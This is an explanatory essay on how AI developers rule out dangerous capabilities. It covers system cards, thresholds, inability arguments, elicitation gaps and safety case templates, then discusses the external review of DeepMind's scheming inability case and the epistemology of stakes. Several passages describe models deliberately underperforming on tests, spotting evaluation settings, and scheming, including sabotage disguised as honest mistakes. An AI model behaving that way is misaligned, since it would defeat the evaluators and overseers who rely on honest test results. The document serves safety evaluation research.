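# Stakes and the evidence needed to rule out dangerous capabilities in frontier AI

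## What developers claim when they rule out a dangerous capability

A negative capability claim is a statement that an AI model lacks a specific ability, or that its ability falls below a specific level. A familiar example is the claim that a model cannot meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic make such claims about frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability level of their time. They usually do so around a release, when they have tested a model and must decide what to do with it.

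### Where the claims appear and what rests on them

Developers usually rule out a dangerous capability in a system card, a document published with a new model that describes its tests and their results. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for instance, assesses the model on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cybersecurity and on harmful manipulation. Developers judge the results against a separate document, the safety framework, which sets out in advance which abilities would worry them and what they will do if they find them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Some developers also write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026)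 lists safety cases among the company's new processes and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it is released to the public.

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, wanted evaluation results to inform decisions on whether to train a model, whether and how to deploy it, what to tell outsiders and how tightly to guard it. OpenAI's rules on cyberattacks show how much can depend on one classification. The top level in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, is called Critical. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown software flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems with no human involved, or if it can plan and run a new kind of attack on a well-protected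 target given only a high-level goal. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place even during development, and must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. OpenAI avoids these requirements if it finds that the model is below Critical, so it benefits from making that finding.

OpenAI and Anthropic no longer claim that their best models lack dangerous capabilities in biology. Anthropic said in its filing for a stock-market listing that its most capable models have shown capabilities that "could provide meaningful assistance" to people seeking chemical or biological weapons, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted it in *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026). OpenAI determined in November 2026 that its GPT-6.2 models meet the High threshold in biology, one level below Critical, so for these models it now rules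 out Critical capabilities instead. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate tests for High and Critical biological capabilities, and the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company as "beginning to prepare" for a model that crosses the Critical threshold.

### The basic terms

A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable severe harm, such as substantial help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine, including cyber-offence, deception and weapons acquisition, and considered harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. They distinguished capability from propensity, which is a model's tendency to put its abilities to harmful use. A negative capability claim concerns only capability. A model that could help design a pathogen but would never do so on its own initiative still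 has the dangerous capability, because a malicious user can ask it to help.

Danger also depends on who is using the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an actor climbing a ladder towards a gate, the point at which the actor could feasibly cause a given harm. Money, training, materials and staff are rungs the actor may already have, and AI can add some of the missing ones. Good laboratory advice may bring a well-equipped organisation to the gate but leave a novice without a laboratory far from it. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the actor, the harm and what the actor could do without the model.

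Uplift is how much better a person performs a task with the model's help than with a stated baseline. The baseline is often ordinary internet access. In Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, for example, the researcher Chen Bo Calvin Zhang asks whether models let novices "perform better than with internet-only resources".

An evaluation is an empirical test of a model's properties. It may be a set of exam questions, a long technical task, an attempt by experts to extract something dangerous, or a trial that compares people who have the model with people who do not. Anthropic's *System card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) covers all four for biological weapons. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' testing, lists what Anthropic discloses about its tests, including human scores for comparison and the scores that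 would rule a capability in or out.

Test results depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training and effort that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test got from a model and what a capable and determined user could get. Anthropic (2026) concedes in its log of changes to its safety framework that some of its evaluations up to October 2024 lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step before it answers. The company thought the risk of having badly underestimated its models was low. Refusals can also hide an ability, so testers often ask for a version of the model that does not refuse. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio reports testing several versions, including one without any biological safeguards,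 and finding mixed changes in biology "rather than a distinct step change". SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later, whereas a malicious user has no such deadline.

Evaluators can make two kinds of error. In a false negative, they treat a model as lacking a dangerous capability that it has, and the developer may release it without the safeguards it needs. A false positive, where they treat the model as having a capability it lacks, leads to restrictions on honest users that protect nobody. Restrictions have drawbacks even when the developer has good reason for them. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI concedes its limits on GPT-6.2 get in the way of some legitimate research into software flaws.

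### Four statements behind "ruled out"

Saying that a model cannot do something means that it would fail with any prompt, tool or user. No number of failed attempts strictly proves this, because a single success would refute it.

"We saw no sign that it can" describes a null result, meaning that the ability did not appear in the tests. The statement stays true even if the ability turns up a month later. Suppose a model succeeds at a task once in every 200 attempts on average, and each attempt is independent. A run of 100 attempts will then produce no success about 61 percent of the time (0.995 to the power of 100). After such a run, the testers could truthfully write that they saw no sign of the ability, but they would be wrong to write that the model cannot do the task.

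Developers' published wording moves between claims about a model's ability and claims about its test results. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 says that "in cybersecurity testing" its models were "unable to carry out" autonomous end-to-end attacks. The second phrase describes ability, but the first limits the claim to test results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes a more guarded finding. Two experts in pandemic science tried to draw ideas for biological threats out of a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, and concluded that it "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". OpenAI had told them to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as an adversary without specialised knowledge might at an early stage. The result is therefore much weaker evidence about what a trained virologist could draw out of the model over several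 months. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities "could go undetected before deployment" because models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, a problem that more attempts would not remove.

A developer that says a model is "below our threshold" is claiming that the model hasn't reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. A model below the threshold can still be quite capable. For example, OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 below Critical in cybersecurity although two versions of it could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits. Meeting a threshold also doesn't require passing the hardest tests. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the Critical threshold, although no model solved any of the 15 most difficult challenges in the cyber tests that Infobae describes.

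Thresholds can also change. Anthropic added one for help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes in March 2025 and revised the one for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, so "below our threshold" means little without a date. Sometimes no threshold exists yet. The outside firm Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own, but according to the passage that Turner quotes from the card, there is no "indicative threshold for what would constitute concerning uplift". Even a low score on that test therefore cannot by itself show that the model is below a threshold.

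"We cannot rule it out" describes the state of the evidence, and a developer can say it while thinking that the model probably lacks the ability. Anthropic made this kind of claim about Claude Opus 4 in 2025, when it could not exclude the degree of help with weapons that its framework ties to stronger safeguards. In its system card for ChatGPT agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, which is how it defines High. It repeated the phrase for GPT-5. OpenAI treated both models as High as a precaution, which makes sense only if the possibility remained open, although the phrase alone could be read as "we saw no sign that it can". Further testing can settle such a case either way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, reports that the company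 now thinks GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical in cybersecurity, after earlier thinking that it might.

A developer may also assert one of these statements while doubting another. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. In the same notice it wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Later that month it rewrote its framework. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the new version as putting less emphasis on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk.

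### Where the stakes could enter

Suppose a developer has finished testing a model for a dangerous capability and found no sign of it. The harm at issue might be trivial or enormous. The claim that higher stakes call for more evidence could mean any of three things.

Developers might be stating their credence, which is their degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability. Stakes seem least relevant to this kind of claim, because the number of people a pandemic would kill has no obvious bearing on whether a model can help to cause one. High stakes may give people a reason to run more tests, but any resulting change in credence would come from the test results.

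Developers might instead be claiming to know that a model lacks a capability. An evaluator who is 99 percent confident of this may still not know it, or be justified in believing it outright. Some philosophers hold that whether someone knows something can depend on the practical stakes, a view called pragmatic encroachment. If so, two people with the same evidence and the same confidence could differ in what they know. Other philosophers reject this view.

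Or they might mean a decision about whether to release the model, restrict it, test it further or stop. It is easy to argue that this decision should depend on the stakes. A 1 percent chance that a model can help someone start a pandemic may well be a reason to hold it back, but the same chance that it can get readers past a newspaper's paywall is not. OpenAI's handling of ChatGPT agent fits this reading, since the company applied the safeguards for High capability without claiming to have shown that the model had reached that level.

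When a developer writes in a system card that a dangerous capability is "ruled out", it expresses a belief, which readers may take as a claim of knowledge. Publishing the statement is also an act, and regulators, customers and other developers may rely on what it says.

The general question is whether a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability needs more evidence when a false negative could be catastrophic. If it does, the stakes might affect how confident evaluators should be, what they can claim to know, or only what the developer may do and publish. Other open questions are how much more evidence would be enough and whether it should come from further attempts, better elicitation or different kinds of tests.

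### Two teams and 100 attempts

In a hypothetical example, two teams test the same frontier model for capabilities with different stakes. Team A wants to know whether the model can solve the picture puzzles that a ticket seller uses to block automated buyers. If it can, touts will get more seats and some concert-goers will pay more. Team B wants to know whether the model can guide a novice through a difficult step in producing a pathogen, a capability that could contribute to mass death.

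Before testing, the two teams assign the same probability to the model having the ability they are looking for. Each team then makes 100 attempts, with equally good prompts, tools and scoring, and a capable model would be equally likely to succeed in either set. Neither team records a success, and both draft the same sentence for the system card: "We have ruled out this capability."

The two teams have equally strong evidence by construction, and differ only in how much harm would result if they were wrong. If both may print the sentence, then 100 failed attempts are enough to support a claim on which a great many lives may depend. Anyone who thinks only Team A may print it has to explain why the same results aren't enough for Team B. It is also possible that neither team should print it, because zero successes in 100 attempts may support only "we saw no sign that it can".

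## How an inability argument is built

Team B's 100 failures are direct evidence only about those 100 attempts. To conclude that the model could not guide a novice through the difficult step, the team needs further premises, such as that its attempts were at least as good as a determined novice's. The results and premises together form an inability argument, a safety argument that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. People often make this argument implicitly. According to the British government's AI Security Institute, in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, they make it whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe.

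### Unable for whom, and with what

Because danger depends on who is using a model, inability does too. For a given kind of actor, budget, set of tools and period of time, a model is unable to help with a task if such actors would not be appreciably more likely to complete the task by using the model well than they would be without it. If the worry is that the model might act on its own, there is no unaided person to compare it with, so the claim is that the model would not complete the task within those limits, however well someone set it up.

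The words "made good use" are important because they cover prompts and programs that no tester has written. The limits are just as important, because someone who can retrain the model may get help from it that someone with only a chat window could not.

An inability argument has to account for the limited time the actor has to work in and for how long the claim will stay true. People keep finding better ways to use a model after its release, so a claim that was true in March may be false by December. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an inability argument with a margin for these improvements. The margin allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps), and for additional training that uses more than 10 percent of the computing power of the original training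 run. Once progress exceeds the margin, the developer has to write a new safety case.

A model may also fail a test for reasons other than inability. It may refuse, it may not be inclined to finish the task, or safeguards may hold it back. Each of these can be hard to tell apart from inability.

An open refusal is easy to recognise, but it is harder to tell when a model has learned to answer dangerous questions vaguely or with small errors. A grader would mark those answers wrong, and the score would look the same as if the model didn't know the answers. The inability claim is about the model without its safeguards, so evaluators have to ask what the same novice could get from a version that hasn't learned to answer this way.

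Low propensity is harder to distinguish from inability when the model lacks persistence. Suppose a model is told to break into a practice network, but each time it stops after 20 minutes and reports that the task is impossible. With a ten-line script that prompts it to continue, it gets in after six hours. Giving up is a matter of propensity, although an employer would probably count it as a lack of skill in an employee. Almost any attacker could write the script, so the model is capable of the task when used by almost any attacker.

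As a safeguard, a company might run a model on machines with no internet connection and report that it cannot attack a power station. This is true of that setup but would become false if the model were moved to a connected machine. The case is less clear when the missing item looks like an ordinary feature of the product. For example, a chat model may be unable to run code, but users can paste the code it writes into their own terminal, so the missing feature stops only people who don't have one.

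*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses separate names for two related arguments. A control argument is that the system cannot do something given its existing safeguards, and an argument from trustworthiness is that it could do the thing but will reliably behave well. The difference between control and inability arguments matters if someone steals the model, because the developer's monitoring and account checks no longer apply. The control argument then fails, but a sound inability argument still holds as long as the thief's money, skills and tools fall within its limits.

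### From the objective to the test score

Goemans and colleagues, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the British institute, wrote an inability argument for cyberattacks as a template for developers to fill in. They use a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. A claim is a statement about the world, such as that the system cannot improve the performance of attackers. Evidence is whatever supports a claim directly, including test results, expert opinion and independent reviews. An argument is the inference from narrower claims to a broader one. Developers keep breaking claims down until they are specific enough for evidence to settle.

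The template relies on two kinds of inference. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, so that "no cyber risk" becomes a separate claim for each kind of cyber risk. Substitution replaces a claim with one about something similar that testers can measure, so that "bad at finding software flaws" becomes "failed this set of flaw-finding exercises". Each inference holds only under an assumption, which the notation records as a side-claim. The side-claim for a decomposition is that the parts cover the whole claim, and for a substitution it is that the thing measured is a valid stand-in for the thing in the original claim. A defeater is a reason a claim might fail despite the evidence for it, and developers should write defeaters into the case so that reviewers can see where it might fail.

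The top-level objective in Goemans and colleagues' safety case template is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it. The template first divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Developers can list conventional attacks and test for them, but they cannot do this for attacks that nobody has thought of. For those, the template relies on monitoring after release, a protocol for revising the safety case and an emergency procedure for taking the system offline. This branch describes how a developer would notice and respond if the model turned out to be capable of such attacks, so it is not an inability argument. Its two defeaters are that harm might occur before the developer responds and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model from the market.

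For conventional attacks, the next step is to choose risk models. A risk model combines a threat actor, a type of attack and a target. In Goemans and colleagues' example, a technical non-expert uses the AI system to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The claim is that the system cannot raise this person to the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice". Developers need to test only the risk models that require the least sophisticated abilities, because a system that cannot manage these is unlikely to manage harder ones.

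Nobody can ethically test a model on a real power grid, so the developer picks proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters somewhere in a target system. Solvers either find the string or don't, so a computer can score the exercises. One set covers discovering flaws and another covers exploiting them. To interpret the scores, the developer should measure how non-experts and apprentices perform with only internet search, and set the thresholds accordingly. Goemans and colleagues concede that volunteers in a study may lack the motives and practical constraints of real attackers.

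The next step is to choose the evaluation settings. In a human uplift experiment, people work on the tasks with the model through a chat interface. In an automated evaluation, the model works as an agent, alone or with occasional hints. The results can differ because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that does more than the attacker could do by chatting with the model. A developer that tests only one setting therefore hasn't ruled out dangerous capabilities in the other.

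Finally, the developer reports the score in each setting and argues that it reflects what the model can do. To support this, the developer has to rule out errors in running the test and show that the testers tried hard enough to elicit the model's capabilities. Modest effort may be enough if the attacker is a novice, but for a sophisticated attacker, testers should try many prompts, add tools, fine-tune the model on relevant data and stop only when no known method promises a large improvement. Experiments on weak elicitation have found that such effort can change results a great deal.

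### Declaring and justifying the premises

This argument depends mainly on three supporting claims, which are that the risk models are complete, the proxy tasks are valid, and the elicitation was adequate. If any of them is false, a model can fail every test and still be dangerous. The test results cannot establish these claims, because the results would be the same whether the claims were true or false.

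Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, identify the same three assumptions in evaluations of existing models. They are more hopeful about justifying them for misuse by people than for AI systems that cause harm on their own initiative. The table lists their judgements beside defeaters from the cyber template.

| Premise | Defeater in the cyber template | Misuse by people | Harm by an AI system acting alone |
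|---|---|---|---|
| The risk models are complete | Governments may keep methods of attack secret | May be justifiable with help from domain experts, but hard for state attackers | Harder, since the system may notice routes that people miss |
| The proxy tasks are valid | Evaluators have incentives to choose tasks that the model does badly | May be justifiable if evaluators understand the threat as well as attackers do | Unclear how anyone could justify it |
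| The elicitation was adequate | Attackers may have better techniques or private data | May be justifiable if evaluators get more access than users | Unclear, since evaluators must get close to the model's true limit |

The two papers differ on what makes a proxy valid. Goemans and colleagues describe proxy tasks as tasks on which performance correlates with the dangerous ability, while Barnett and Thiergart want success on the proxy to be necessary for success at the dangerous task. A claim that a model lacks an ability needs the stricter condition. Marks in a driving theory test correlate with driving skill, but plenty of people who would fail the theory test can drive. Goemans and colleagues accept this in their own side-claim, which requires a score below the threshold to imply that the risk model is of no concern. A correlation is some evidence for that but does not establish it.

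Testing only the easiest risk models has a similar weakness, because it assumes that what is easy for people is also easy for a model. Barnett and Thiergart think that an AI system might exploit weaknesses "in inhuman ways" that need no competence at the proxy tasks. Ranking risk models by ease can also miss increases in the scale of attacks. A model that teaches a novice nothing may still let an expert attack many targets in the time that one used to take, and Goemans and colleagues say that their framework does not yet handle larger and more frequent attacks.

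The template also gives no evidence for three side-claims. The first, that every attack is either conventional or novel, is true by definition. The second is that the developer has considered every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks, and the third is that careless testing and deliberate underperformance by the model are the only ways to underestimate its capabilities. The second and third are less certain. Goemans and colleagues mark all three as assumptions, which is an advantage of writing the argument out.

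Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require this kind of openness. Developers would have to publish a list of the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify each one and submit the justifications to outside experts, withholding only what might give malicious actors ideas. If a justification is inadequate, nobody should infer anything about the model's capabilities beyond the specific tests. In that case, Team B could report that the model failed 100 attempts, but could not claim to have ruled out the capability.

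Claims about future models need more support than claims about current ones. A developer that tests every few months relies on warning signs appearing before dangerous capabilities do. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this practice, including that the precursor abilities are necessary for the dangerous one and that the dangerous one takes sufficiently more computing power to reach. They think nobody can currently justify either assumption rigorously. They say the developer should stop if the assumptions behind a high-risk system do not hold with very high probability.

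This last demand is much easier to dispute than the demand for a list of assumptions. Declaring assumptions takes a developer little effort and helps every reader of its system card. But Barnett and Thiergart themselves say that many of the assumptions have no good justification today, so a regulator that applied the rule strictly would halt most frontier development whatever the tests found. Whether that is fair depends on who should bear the burden of proof.

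Even a developer with decent support for every premise should be less confident that all of them hold. If it is 90 percent confident in each of the three, and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is about 73 percent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). In the other 27 percent of cases, the model may still lack the ability, but the argument does not support that conclusion. Goemans and colleagues treat every claim in the template as either true or false, and suggest that later versions attach probabilities to the claims and carry them up through the argument.

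### Why the threshold has no number

The top-level objective in the cyber template refers to "unacceptable" risk without giving a figure. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold because nobody can yet reliably evaluate a frontier model against a quantitative one. They think that linking test scores to a numerical probability of disaster would suggest a rigour the field lacks. They admit that "unacceptable" leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

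Buhl and colleagues had included an illustrative threshold in their sketch, under which a risk is unacceptable if the system has a chance of one in ten million or more, per year, of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Marie Buhl and Jonas Schuett worked on both papers, so the change is unlikely to reflect a dispute over whether numbers are desirable. The difficulty is that a developer may know its model solved 12 of 40 exercises and still have no way to turn that into a yearly probability of mass death.

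A second reason for leaving the figure out is that how much risk is acceptable depends partly on the system's benefits, which makes it a question of values. Goemans and colleagues assume that someone outside the safety case has already answered it. The AI Security Institute also left the thresholds open and pointed to work then under way between governments.

The template therefore gives no rule for how much more evidence a worse harm requires. Stakes can still affect the argument at several points. Whoever decides what counts as unacceptable can consider them, and a developer can set its capability thresholds low enough that somewhat underestimating the model does no damage. Stakes are harder to account for in elicitation, because the template ties the required effort to the attacker's sophistication. That is a poor guide to the size of the harm, since even an unsophisticated actor like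 Team B's novice could cause a pandemic.

The AI Security Institute says that confidence in an inability argument should also fall as test results approach the level at which a system would count as unsafe, because small errors in the proxies, thresholds or elicitation can then change the conclusion. For more capable systems, it expects developers to add arguments about safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have already reached that point in biology. A developer that relies on safeguards against misuse still needs inability arguments, for example that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

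### Google DeepMind's case and its reviewers

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The case concludes that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm that way. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument with two branches. The first is that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and the setting in which it runs. The second, based on proxy tasks, is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. If both branches are true, the model cannot cause severe harm through scheming.

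Six reviewers worked on the case for about a day a week over three months. They first read it separately to avoid influencing each other. Then they checked its scope and logic, drew up their own account of how the model could cause harm, weighed the evidence and wrote counter-cases. They set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, to counter the bias of people who review their own work. DeepMind had little part in the process. It clarified the main claim at the start and was able to comment on a draft.

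The reviewers found that the least supported premise was that the model would need outstanding stealth. DeepMind bases this premise on the claim that humans under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. It cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy. As counterexamples, they cited two accidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and caused estimated losses of at least 2 billion dollars in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost over 460 million dollars.

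The examples are less decisive than they look. The reviewers count financial losses as severe only above 1 billion dollars, and Knight Capital's loss was smaller. Both events were also accidents, so DeepMind could reply that they show nothing about what a schemer would need, which is what its case is about. That reply works only if DeepMind narrows the main claim in its diagram, which says that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned" and doesn't mention scheming. Even then, if one bad change can get through ordinary checks by accident, a schemer might get sabotage through without exceptional stealth by making it look like an honest mistake.

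The sources that DeepMind cites support the view that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness. According to the reviewers, these sources do not establish that "basic" awareness is the right minimum, and the case does not define the term. The model could also gain awareness it lacks on its own from its surroundings. A prompt may state where it is running, and stored memory may let it piece together facts over many sessions, but the tests mostly covered the model alone in single sessions.

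The reviewers then judged how strongly the test results support each claim, using words because numerical estimates would have been too subjective. They found moderate support for the claim that the model does not reliably show the abilities on DeepMind's own tasks. They found only weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in deployment, since it could also have failed because the tasks were too narrow or because it used tools poorly. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests follow one pattern, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests.

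DeepMind could also point out that it had already listed many of these defeaters, including that AI systems may act faster than people can check and that its human baselines were few and noisy. It claimed only that the model was "almost certainly incapable", and extended the case only to immediate successors within four months. The reviewers answer that listing a doubt does not resolve it, and that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable. DeepMind could also object to the standard, because the reviewers judged the case as support for a deployment decision without knowing whether the company had used it for one or meant it as research. The reviewers do not claim to have shown that the model can scheme, and they say that the gaps reflect the state of the field.

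One counter-case would count against almost any inability argument about severe harm. The reviewers note that safety-critical industries typically require failure probabilities of about one in a billion, which no known method can demonstrate by testing a system only from the outside. A developer could fairly answer that no frontier model has met this standard, but it would then have to say which lower standard it is using and why that is enough.

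A narrower claim, better definitions and more varied tests could fix most of these faults. The reliance on oversight is more serious because it changes what kind of argument this is. If the model would need outstanding stealth only because people are watching it, the case depends on a safeguard. The reviewers noticed on their first reading that the text describes an inability argument, while the discussion of oversight suggests a control argument. Someone who concluded that the model is simply incapable might relax the oversight, which would remove the reason for believing that conclusion.

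The dependence also limits who else can use the result. DeepMind wrote the case for "internal deployment" without specifying whether that means DeepMind itself or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. Later in 2026, two of the reviewers returned to the case with a new team. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical robot manufacturer that wants a frontier model to write its product code, and treats DeepMind's case as a possible component of the manufacturer's own safety case. The manufacturer would have different oversight and tools, so it could not simply adopt DeepMind's conclusion.

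### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for frontier AI have borrowed the name of an established method but left out much of its substance. In aviation or nuclear power, a safety case begins when development begins and stays in use until the system is decommissioned. It records the identified hazards, what engineers did to remove or reduce each one, and who accepted the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues write that aircraft are safe because of decisions throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". By contrast, AI safety cases mostly justify a finished system on the ground that its developers cannot find problems with it.

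Some of this criticism has little to do with inability. Inability arguments don't rely on safeguards, so they don't need to record how well safeguards work. The AI Security Institute also presented the cyber template as a proof of concept for part of a safety case, and said that a full safety case would cover matters such as organisational culture and staff training.

The point about testing, however, affects inability arguments more than any other kind. A control argument describes something the developer built, whereas an inability argument may consist only of tests the model failed and the premises that connect those failures to the conclusion. Feakins and colleagues also find a specific fault in the cyber template, which attaches evidence directly to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks, with no argument in between. This breaks the template's own rule that only specific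 claims can rest directly on evidence. Good monitoring after release is a reason to expect a quick response, but not a reason to believe that the model is unable to mount a novel attack. Writing out the argument would have exposed this gap.

AI developers may not be able to do what aircraft engineers do. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that classical safety cases assume precise specifications, stable designs and known ways of failing. Developers don't specify a frontier model's abilities in advance. They train it on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and find out afterwards what it can do. The cyber template centres on capability tests, which Lee and colleagues regard as a necessary change of method because the models are too opaque for anyone to prove their limits by analysis.

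Design decisions cannot replace tests of a model, but they can provide a different kind of evidence. Feakins and colleagues mention changes to training that limit a model's chemical and biological capabilities. Suppose Team B's developer had removed the relevant virology from the training data. The team would then have a reason, independent of its testers' skill, to expect the model to fail, and its 100 failures would be more convincing evidence of inability. That reason would not apply to someone with the missing papers and the means to retrain the model, who could put the knowledge back.

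Records of development also matter because models change after testing. The DeepMind reviewers warn that results for one version do not automatically carry over to the next, and developers update frontier models continually between major releases. An aircraft manufacturer has to control changes to its aircraft and test again where those changes could affect safety. Without similar controls, an AI developer may have a good inability argument only for an earlier version of the model it now runs.

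## Whether high stakes change what an evaluator knows

An evaluator can justify every premise of an inability argument and still fall short of certainty. Suppose the model in the two-team example can neither solve picture puzzles nor guide a novice through a step in producing a pathogen. The two teams have equally strong evidence for their claims, and both believe them. Team A may well know that its claim is true, but it is less clear that Team B does.

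Defenders of pragmatic encroachment hold that Team B may not know, just because a mistake would have much worse consequences. In *Varieties of Pragmatic Encroachment*, Gao contrasts this with purism, the view that knowledge depends only on factors that bear on the truth of a belief, such as the quality of the evidence and the reliability of the method. A purist would therefore reach the same conclusion about whether each team knows.

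### The bank cases

The philosopher Keith DeRose introduced the standard example in 1992. He and his wife drive past their bank on a Friday afternoon, see long queues and consider depositing their pay on Saturday instead. In the first version, the deposit isn't urgent. When his wife says that many banks close on Saturdays, he replies that he knows this one will be open, because he found it open on a Saturday two weeks earlier. In the second version, they have just written a large and important cheque, which will bounce unless the money is in their account before Monday. His wife asks whether he knows that the bank will be open. He is as confident as before, but he answers "Well, no" and goes in to make sure.

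Both answers sound right, although his evidence is the same and only the consequences of a mistake differ. In Jason Stanley's 2005 version, the customer is Hannah, and Stanley concludes that she knows when little is at stake but not when a lot is. With more evidence, she can know even when the stakes are high. Hernandez and Laskowski (2021), in *Practical reasons for belief without stakes*, imagine that Hannah passes a sign on the bank reading "Open Seven Days a Week". They think she then clearly knows, even with her mortgage payment at risk.

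Perhaps the worried customer lacks knowledge only because he stops believing that the bank will be open. Purists could accept that, since knowledge requires belief. Fantl and McGrath respond in *Pragmatic Encroachment* by changing the story so that the customer still says "I know" and his wife tells him that he doesn't. They see little difference between the two versions.

### The argument from action

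Intuitions about a bank are weak support for such a surprising view. McGrath (2016), in *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?*, accepts that readers may reasonably demand more support and sets out an argument he developed with Jeremy Fantl. In this argument, "warrant" means the strength of a person's support for a claim.

1. If you know a claim, you have enough warrant for it to be one of your reasons for acting.
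2. If you have enough warrant for it to be one of your reasons, you have enough for it to justify you in acting.
3. The same warrant can be enough to justify acting at low stakes, in a case where you know the claim, but not enough at high stakes.

It follows that whether you know a claim can vary with the stakes while your warrant stays the same. McGrath's example is a traveller in Boston who overhears a stranger say that the arriving train is the slow local. If the traveller just wants to reach Providence at some point, the remark may be enough for them to know that the train is the local. But suppose the traveller's career depends on getting to Foxboro on time, and only the local stops there. The traveller should then ask someone else before boarding, and so, according to the argument, doesn't yet know that the train is the local.

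The same reasoning applies to Team B. Suppose the team knows that the model lacks the ability, and also knows that if the model lacks it, the best option is to release the model without biological safeguards. The team can then infer that delaying for more tests is worse, and it would be absurd to choose an option it knows to be worse. Yet with so many lives at risk and some chance of error remaining, the team should run the tests. Fantl and McGrath would conclude that the team doesn't know that the model lacks the ability.

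They support the first premise with the example of someone who checks the ice on a frozen pond to decide whether to walk across. People use the same facts to form beliefs and to decide what to do, so it would be odd for this person to learn that the ice is thick enough, draw conclusions from that about what is true, and then refuse to use it in deciding whether to cross.

Gao reports that Brian Weatherson reaches a similar conclusion from decision theory. If you know that something won't happen, you can ignore it when you compare your options. Suppose you know that your partner is at home because you hear their voice in the next room. Someone then offers you a bet that gets you a piece of candy if you are right and 1,000 years of torture if you are wrong. If you still know that your partner is at home, you can ignore the possibility of being wrong and should take the bet. Since taking it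 would be crazy, Weatherson concludes that you no longer know this once you are offered the bet.

### Hawthorne's and Stanley's versions

Defenders of pragmatic encroachment disagree about how closely knowledge and action are linked. Baril, in *Pragmatic encroachment and practical reasons*, summarises Fantl and McGrath as holding that knowing a claim is enough to make it reasonable to act as if it were true. In 2008, John Hawthorne and Stanley held that knowledge is both necessary and sufficient for treating a claim as a reason for action. On their principle, a developer that doesn't know its model is harmless may not use "the model is harmless" as a reason, though it could still reason from "the model is probably harmless".

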